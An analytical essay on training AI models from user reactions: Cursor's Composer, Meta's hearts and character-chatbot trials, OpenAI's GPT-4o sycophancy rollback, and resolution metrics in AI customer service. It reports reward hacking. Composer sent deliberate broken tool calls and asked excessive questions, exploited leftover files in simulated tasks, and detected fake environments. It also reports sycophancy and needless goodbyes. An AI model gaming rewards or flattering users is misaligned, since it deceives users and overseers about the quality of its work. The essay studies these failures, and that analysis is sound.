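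Even for one person, accepting a suggestion can mean different things at different moments. Mozannar and colleagues' earlier *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) had 21 programmers look back at their coding sessions and label what they had been doing. They accepted 98% of suggestions when they were putting off thinking about them, but 12% when they were thinking about what new code to write. Some accepted a suggestion just to see it with the editor's colour highlighting, or to see what Copilot would suggest next.

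Failing to press Tab is also an unclear signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the software records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If the programmer turns away to answer a colleague, the training data will therefore show a rejection.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks, but simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that scores on public coding benchmarks often correlate only loosely with real usefulness, partly because benchmark tasks are specified in much more detail than real requests.

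*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor started training on real users as well. Each training cycle has five steps.

1. Cursor puts the current version into service, and software in the editor records how users respond to it.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them.
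4. Cursor runs the new version through stored tests to look for anything that has got significantly worse. They include CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the behaviour of the current version. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so training needs large batches.

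Cursor reports these results from A/B testing with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest. If 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 82% persist now. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample size or margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the figures are. The shorter wait may also have made some users less dissatisfied. If the reward included persistence and dissatisfaction, better scores on them show only that training improved the measures it rewarded. A count of bugs found later would be stronger evidence of better code.

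Both user measures still improve on a record of acceptance alone, because they reflect what happens afterwards. In an April 2026 post on how it evaluates its agent, Cursor says it tracks the fraction of proposed code that remains after fixed intervals and has an LLM judge read the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the agent did its job, while a pasted error report suggests it didn't.

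### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call has a reward of 0, which gives the model an incentive to make broken calls. Reinforcement learning makes the failed attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability can shift to the broken calls, which are never penalized. Cursor Tab's reward is zero when it shows nothing because its designers sometimes wanted it to stay quiet. Composer had acquired a similar option by accident, on tasks where the user was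 waiting for help.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. Any company that filters out failed or malformed conversations before training could create the same loophole, because its rule for discarding data is part of the reward.

Composer also gamed its reward in a way that was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wanted the agent to ask questions when a request was ambiguous and not to rush to change code. The incentive to ask should have reversed once the agent knew enough to start work, but because of a quirk in the reward, it never did. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply.

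Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. A fixed penalty for every question would have discouraged useful questions too. One set of Cursor's later tests for Composer 2 measures how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another checks that it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that just asks more questions or makes more edits should have trouble doing well on both.

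### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage from data collection to the reward formula can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just raises the model's score, because real users want their work done and will react when it isn't. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

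In some of Cursor's simulated tasks, the agent must rebuild a feature that has been deleted from a program. In a May 2026 post about Composer 2.5, Cursor describes how the model found a leftover cache file on one such task and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. On another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Live training removes that sort of shortcut, because when a customer wants a new feature, there is no deleted version to recover.

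Live training also removes the difference between simulated and real work. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

But neither of the live hacks depended on fooling users. Someone who asks for a bug fix and gets a broken tool call or another question knows that the bug is still there. The reward just didn't reflect their annoyance. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, and it also used monitoring tools to find the shortcuts in simulated training. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but both hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

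Users sometimes reward poor work. A programmer may accept flawed code because repairing it is quicker than rejecting it and starting again. Suppose writing a function by hand takes 10 minutes and repairing the agent's version takes 4. Accepting the agent's version saves 6 minutes. A perfect version would save nearly 10, but a reward based only on acceptance would be the same for both. Training on that reward pushes the agent towards code that is just good enough to keep.

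The table shows what different measures would record in some typical cases. The entries are illustrative.

| What happened | Accepted | Persists | Dissatisfied follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is correct and stays | Yes | Yes | No |
| User repairs nearly correct code by hand | Yes | In part | No |
| Code has a bug that nobody notices for a month | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code is correct, but the user changes plans and deletes it | Yes | No | No |
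| User accepts the code to look at it, then deletes it | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Measuring persistence largely solves the repair problem if Cursor counts how much of the code survives, because repairs replace some of the agent's lines. But code with an unnoticed bug still gets the best possible score on all three measures, just as correct code does. If the model starts writing code in a style that makes faults harder to notice, training on these measures will reinforce that style.

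Cursor expects feedback to become clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That seems plausible where the user can test the result directly, for example by clicking a new button to see if it works. But longer tasks also produce more code than people are likely to read carefully, and the median task in CursorBench already changes 181 lines. On such tasks, Cursor would do better to add tests and expert code review to the reward than to rely on users' reactions.

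The slowest reaction is to stop using the product, and Composer has trouble detecting this, as Bing did. Bing's users could see that their results were poor, but during the experiment they searched again and clicked on ads, and both counted in the bug's favour. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A developer who gradually stops trusting it over two months will have used hundreds of versions by then, so the loss won't show up in the feedback on any single version. Cursor could measure it by keeping a random group of users on a fixed version for several months and comparing how often they and other users come back.

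## Live products that trained on reactions and engagement

Companies that run conversational products look at whether people liked a reply, kept talking or came back. They use these signals because a chat about someone's bad day can't be tested the way code can, where a mistake eventually leads to a program that doesn't work. Meta and OpenAI have both trained on signals like these, and both have published accounts of what went wrong.

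### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these reactions into a reward.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to stay. Hearts predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week better than thumbs-up did, after controlling for factors such as the number of prompts the user sent on the first day. But this compares different people. If hearts predict retention only because enthusiastic users both give hearts and stay, getting a less enthusiastic user to give one won't make that user stay.

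They then trained a reward model on a million examples from live conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Only 0.1% of replies naturally got one, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. To prevent this, they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in the training examples. When the model compared a reply that had received a heart with one that hadn't, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

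A heart applies to a single reply, without the rejected alternative that a grader's comparison includes. To test how much this matters, the researchers removed one reply from each pair in a public set of comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs.

The reward model also predicted live results well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured in A/B tests. Meta could therefore tell before a release whether a new version would probably get more hearts. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation might not hold for versions that are.

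The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
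| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, when one user can give many hearts. The interval for the larger gain, 18.7% to 37.4%, would stay above zero even if it were considerably wider.

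The researchers say helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside these gains, which is generous given that they report helpfulness losses of 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness reward is a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the drop of 0.07 at the lower weight means that graders would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight means about 56%. So the lower weight reduced helpfulness only a little, while the higher one reduced it noticeably.

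Safety violations rose by about an eighth at both weights. Users seldom react to a refusal with a heart, so the reward model scored refusals lower even when refusing was right. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little effect, and then relied on the safety reward, which didn't fully compensate.

### The needless goodbyes

Users often react with a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, and the trained models said goodbye more often. They also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye after every message.

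Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but goodbyes had already nearly tripled at the lower one. The lower weight accounts for about 60% of the total increase in goodbyes but only a third of the total gain in hearts. One of their sample replies from the lower-weight version responds to a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. At the higher weight, about 2.1% more of the replies contained "bye". If those replies were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would add about 21 hearts per million replies, out of a gain of 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the change in tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks while staying about the same length. Suppressing the word "bye" would still leave the model warmer and somewhat less helpful.

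The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers considered it likely to be useful only for tone and style. They suggest it would be better to reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This prevents charm from making up for a less useful answer, as it can when the two scores are combined in a weighted sum.

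This trial showed that training on reactions produces more reactions, and that the reward model still predicted them reasonably well even under some optimisation. Han and colleagues did not report whether users of the trained versions came back more often. They suggest exploring retention and trust as signals in future work.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

A second Meta project did measure whether people came back. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven mostly in-house and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. The stated goal was engagement, and Meta judged each released version by a seven-day A/B test with about 10% of traffic in each group.

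The tests used two measures, which amount to

breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total activity ÷ number of users who were active at all,

where activity could be, for example, the number of messages sent. Depth needs careful reading because it leaves out people who never showed up. Suppose 80 users send 24 messages each and 20 users send 4 each, so that depth is 20. If a new version drives away the 20 light users, depth rises to 24, a gain of 20%, and nobody is chatting more. A rise in depth is therefore convincing only if breadth holds up.

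Both measures depend on everything a user does over a week, so neither can serve directly as the reward for a single reply. Meta instead asked trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging and fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to their choices, which supplied the main reward. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as whether they would continue the conversation within 10 minutes or give a thumbs-up, but treated these as secondary because live signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta could check and balance the annotators' comparisons, for instance by discarding pairs in which one reply was much longer.

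The results for the eight released versions follow. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. Meta calculated it separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
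| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their detailed figures show only six, and in only four of those are both gains distinguishable from zero with 95% confidence. Some of the improvement came from new features. Meta estimates that image generation, introduced in version 9, raised breadth by 1.7%, which is about the version's total gain in breadth.

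Still, this is good evidence that a company can raise engagement by training on what annotators find engaging, provided it keeps the data current. Meta compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The reward models also became less accurate as their data aged. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched the annotators' preference in 61% of September's live-chat comparisons but only 50% of October's, which is no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy with little loss on older batches.

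### How version 12 failed

On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest figure of any release. But engagement breadth barely changed, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation, saying that training had pushed the model towards replies on which the reward model's scores were unreliable. As evidence, the internal win rate fell to 43.7% while the win rate on user traffic rose sharply. A model that was better overall should have done well on both sets of prompts, so the split suggests that version 12 had learned quirks of the reward model's scores on user traffic. This inference is plausible, but Meta doesn't report testing it by retraining version 12 with less optimisation.

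The pattern across versions fits it as well. When the table is sorted by win rate on user prompts, breadth rises almost steadily, from −0.4% at a 52.2% win rate to 8.8% at 68.1%, then falls to nearly zero at 70.7%. This resembles the over-optimisation curves from laboratory experiments, but only one version lies beyond the peak, and the features, baselines and reward models changed between versions.

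Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts, and it had the best breadth result of any version. Version 11, released before the rule, was also over the limit and did very well. Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues give the limit as 70%, which would fit the record better. One failure is not enough to show where the threshold should be. The gap between the win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and under 3 for version 11.

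Version 12 and the hearts trial failed for different reasons. In the hearts trial, the reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts are a narrow measure of a good reply. An A/B test that counted hearts would have scored the goodbyes as an improvement. With version 12, the reward model mispredicted how users would respond, and a seven-day A/B test was enough to expose the error.

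### Four biases in what users click

Nie and colleagues also examined the models that predicted user behaviour, and found four biases that made them unsuitable as direct rewards.

Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, then give one to the concrete answer that the question made possible. The last reply gets all the credit. A model trained on this signal will learn to skip the question and write a long answer straight away. (Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, because its reward made questions too attractive.)

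Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learns to score pleasantries highly. This produced the goodbyes in the hearts trial, and Nie and colleagues compare it to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

The rate of positive reactions also varies by use. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 2% of replies in romantic role-play and 0.5% of replies to image requests. A reward model can then predict reactions fairly well by detecting romantic role-play, without learning what makes one romantic reply better than another.

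The user's mood from earlier turns has a similar effect. A user who has just written that the story is wonderful will probably like the next reply too, so the reward model learns to base its score on the user's last message instead of the reply.

GRPO, the algorithm Meta eventually settled on, limits the direct harm from biases of use and mood. It judges each reply against others written for the same prompt, so a bonus that every reply gets for a cheerful conversation cancels out. But these biases also make the reward model look accurate in tests when it has learned little about the replies themselves. The hearts model's 85% accuracy may be misleading for the same reason, because the pairs came from different conversations. A reply can also change which kind of conversation it seems to belong to, for example by turning flirtatious when the user asked for a picture.

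Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta kept the behaviour models out of direct reinforcement learning. It used only two of them, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Their scores served only as extra inputs when ranking candidate replies for the training data, where a flawed score does less damage. Even this use calls for some caution, because in a small study the scores kept rising from version 7 through version 12 and so did not predict version 12's failure.

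Removing the reward for a behaviour doesn't always stop it, either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations, so Meta now cleans up the prompts as well.

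### The GPT-4o rollback

In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the training reward. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. OpenAI defends the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a poor business idea, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The primary reward scores the honest reply 0.4 higher, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. If w is the weight on thumbs and 1 − w the weight on the primary reward, the honest reply leads by

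0.4(1 − w) − w = 0.4 − 1.4w.

The honest reply leads by 0.26 when w is 0.1 and by 0.12 when w is 0.2. At 0.3 it trails by 0.02, so training starts to reinforce flattery. If three separate changes each add the equivalent of 0.1 to w, a team that tests them one at a time will find the honest reply comfortably ahead every time, even though the three together would reinforce flattery.

Before the release, offline tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it, and its testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the model based on the offline and A/B results, despite some testers' unease.

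OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the process took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI promised that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results were good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain the known limitations of each update. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted that the update focused too much on short-term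 feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

### How much the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI's account establishes what was in the update, what the tests showed and who was overruled, but it is more tentative about the cause. OpenAI describes its view of the combined changes' role as an early assessment and says that user feedback *likely* amplified the shift. It published no comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, which would settle the question.

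*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), later added more detail, much of it from unnamed employees. It reports that OpenAI called the April version HH. In A/B tests, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily. After the rollback, teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

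But the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had this problem. OpenAI didn't roll back further because GG, released in March, had improvements in maths, science and coding that it wanted to keep. If GG was already sycophantic, the thumbs reward that HH introduced can't fully explain the problem.

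Another likely cause is feedback from side-by-side comparisons, in which ChatGPT sometimes shows people two replies and asks which they prefer. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that OpenAI made millions of these comparisons a day and had used them heavily to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models, and brought a large jump in ChatGPT's daily users. Schechner and colleagues also report that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

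The A/B test may have been right about what users liked, despite the outcry that followed. The people who complained in public were the most vocal users, and the typical user may have been happy. Flattery might also please people at first and annoy them with repetition, as OpenAI suggested when it said that it had neglected how people's interactions change over time. OpenAI has published no figures that would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, users' approval was a poor reason to override the testers, because it can't detect flattery.

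### Engagement and benefit

Neither Meta nor OpenAI measured in these trials whether the people who chatted more were better off. This may be forgivable for a character chatbot, since people use it for entertainment and coming back is decent evidence that they enjoyed it. When people want advice, coming back is weaker evidence that the assistant helped them. They may return because it flatters them and is more agreeable than anyone else in their life.

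Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. This makes it hard to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit, though it doesn't show that use caused the harm, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more.

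Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Families have sued OpenAI. People disagree about how far the chatbot caused these crises, and OpenAI is among those who say the question is open.

Such harm would be hard to detect in ordinary A/B tests even if someone looked for it, and OpenAI at that point was not looking. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version raised that rate by a fifth. In a test with 100,000 users in each group, about 84 people would show signs instead of 70, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, the same increase would affect about 112,000 people. The same test could still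 show, with high statistical confidence, that average liking and return visits had risen.

Averages also hide people who feel they have benefited. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less effusive. Many users were furious, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. One user told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a measure of success. When OpenAI was preparing to retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026), or perhaps 100,000 people. Their attachment is real, and a company could reasonably give it some weight. But the company can't tell from this measurement whether the model helped these people or made them dependent, because both would produce the same result.

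### What OpenAI has done with feedback since

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not specify the new weights or measures. The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a better measure of success than minutes spent, but HH had increased return visits too.

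But OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure to increase engagement. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In a December memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the worst effects of this approach were by then under control. OpenAI told them that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

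That may well be true. When Han and colleagues gave hearts a lower weight, helpfulness fell only slightly, so a small weight on user feedback can be tolerable. But outsiders can't check how much weight OpenAI gives it, and a target for daily users gives its staff a reason to increase that weight.

User feedback can also help without serving as a reward. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it tested the model on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in those conversations. The users' complaints only select the conversations, and the score depends on whether the claims are accurate, so a model can't improve it by being charming. The method misses errors that users don't notice, and users are especially unlikely to flag a flattering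 answer.

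## What usage logs show about closed requests and follow-up messages

Few users report an error or click thumbs up or down. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 1% to 3%. The other users send another message or leave, and the company has to infer from its logs which of them got what they wanted. In customer service, this inference also affects billing, because several providers charge for each request their assistant resolves.

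### When leaving counts as a resolution

Intercom calls a resolution confirmed when the customer says the answer helped, and assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help. It reports a separate rate for each, along with a deflection rate, which in customer service usually means the share of requests that never reach human staff. In 2026, Intercom gave a headline average resolution rate of 67%, which counts both kinds of resolution.

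Intercom does not count a resolution when a customer ignores a clarifying question from the assistant, because the assistant has not yet given an answer. If a customer gets a useless answer and leaves in frustration, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges for it, unless the assistant detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Some companies have the assistant collect details before a handover. Intercom also charges if a customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving those details. This seems to conflict with its promise elsewhere on the same page never to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

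Since May 2026, Zendesk, a competitor, has followed 72 hours of silence with an additional check, in which a language model reads the conversation and assesses whether the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved. If the model classifies it as resolved, Zendesk records a verified resolution, which uses up some of the buyer's allowance. Otherwise it records a contained resolution, which is free.

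This is better than relying on silence alone, but the model's only input is the conversation text. The airline assistant's empty promise would probably pass, since the text describes a completed refund. The customer also has no reason to complain within 72 hours about money due in 5 to 7 business days.

Zendesk changed its headline rate at the same time, as Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains:

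old rate = verified ÷ all conversations

new rate = (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations

Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 500 end in a verified resolution and 150 in a contained one. The old rate, which counts only verified resolutions, is 50%, and the new rate, which counts both, is 65%, though the assistant hasn't changed. Zendesk warned buyers that their rate might rise, and it is recalculating up to two years of past data to keep its charts consistent. A manager who compares a figure written down in April with June's will still see a false improvement.

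### The seller's stake in the count

In April 2026, HubSpot switched its customer-service assistant from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At the 65% resolution rate HubSpot reports, 1,000 conversations now cost $325 instead of $1,000. HubSpot argues that the buyer no longer takes the risk, because the buyer pays nothing when the assistant fails. This helps buyers and gives the seller a good reason to improve the product.

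It also gives the seller a reason to define "resolved" generously. The seller usually writes the definition, and its software does the counting. The buyer may not challenge an inflated count, because a customer who gives up saves the buyer the cost of a human conversation, at least until that customer takes their business elsewhere. The customer loses straight away and has no say in the count.

Some buyers have checked by hand. An Intercom customer posting as bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, went through four weeks of tickets. The assistant had taken part in 40, and Intercom's software had marked 16 of them as resolved, but the assistant had not solved 9 of those 16. The true rate was therefore 7 in 40, or 17.5%, instead of the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip.)

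A Zendesk customer commenting on the company's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* tested about 100 tickets under older rules and found that about 30% had not really been resolved automatically. Those rules, described in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, covered automatic emails that suggest help articles. A request could count as resolved if the person who made it clicked on an article and neither they nor the staff wrote anything for 72 hours. So when staff took more than three days to answer, the assistant could get credit for requests still waiting in the queue.

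These counts are small and come from people with a complaint, and satisfied buyers rarely post audits. The counts show that large errors happen but give little idea of how common they are.

### The same log, three different assistants

Suppose an assistant has handled 1,000 chats that are now closed. In 300, the customer asked for a person. In the other 700, the customer left without replying to the assistant's last answer, so the provider assumes the request was resolved and charges $0.99 per chat, or $693 in total.

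| Silent customers who gave up | Requests really resolved | True resolution rate | Price per real resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 70% | $0.99 |
| 10% | 630 | 63% | $1.10 |
| 30% | 490 | 49% | $1.41 |

The provider's log looks the same in all three cases, so comparing reported rates can also put two assistants in the wrong order. If an assistant with a reported rate of 70% has a true rate of 49%, a rival with a reported rate of 60% is better if only 10% of its silent customers gave up, because its true rate is then 54%.

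A single A/B test between similar versions may avoid this error, because roughly the same share of silent customers will have given up with each version. In training, though, an assistant can raise its score either by solving more requests or by frustrating more people into giving up, and the log records both the same way.

### Leaving because the answer worked

Treating all silence as failure would be just as wrong. The same problem arose earlier with search engines. Someone who searches for the weather in Oslo and reads the temperature on the results page has no reason to click on anything. In a 2009 paper, Jane Li, Scott Huffman and Akihito Tokuda of Google studied such searches, which they called "good abandonment". They found that the searcher may have been satisfied in a significant portion of all abandoned searches, and in a larger portion on phones than on computers.

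Few people thank a customer service chatbot, and someone who asks about opening hours, gets them and closes the window has been well served. A customer who goes silent after asking about a disputed charge is much more likely to have given up. The share of silent customers who gave up therefore probably varies a lot by type of request, and a company should estimate it separately for each.

A modest sample is enough for a useful estimate. If staff follow up 200 randomly chosen silent customers from the example and find that 40 gave up, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 26%. That puts the true resolution rate between 52% and 60%. Finding out what happened to these customers is harder, because they have already shown that they don't write back. A survey misses those who ignore it. Records of later calls and payment disputes cover more people, but they miss customers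 who simply switched to a competitor.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, interpreted a user's silence in the opposite way to Intercom. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early social chatbot from Meta. One of its signals labelled a chatbot message good if the user replied and bad if the user left. The researchers trained a classifier to predict this label, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies each time, and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

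Crowdworkers did not prefer the resulting messages to the original chatbot's. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because provoking people is a good way to get a reply. The content of users' replies was a better signal than whether they replied. Another version aimed for joyful replies of at least five words. Crowdworkers preferred its messages by 9.5 points, and 8.5% of them were controversial, half the original share.

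### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used numbers like these to judge its assistant, which runs on OpenAI models. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* quotes in full. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said the assistant matched human agents on customer satisfaction, cut repeat inquiries by 25%, and finished requests in under 2 minutes, down from 11 with human agents.

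Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. By then Klarna was testing a group of remote human agents who log in when they want to work. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know they could always reach a person. But Klarna was adding people to a system that still relied mainly on AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was still "AI-first", and Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks (March, 2025, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*).

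Quality could have declined without showing up in the 2024 figures, even if all of them were accurate. Satisfaction scores come only from customers who answer the survey. If the assistant took the easier two-thirds of chats, equal scores don't show that it was as skilled as the agents who handled the rest. A chat can end quickly because the customer got an answer or because the customer gave up. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most convincing figure because it records what people did later, though customers who have given up on getting help won't ask again either.

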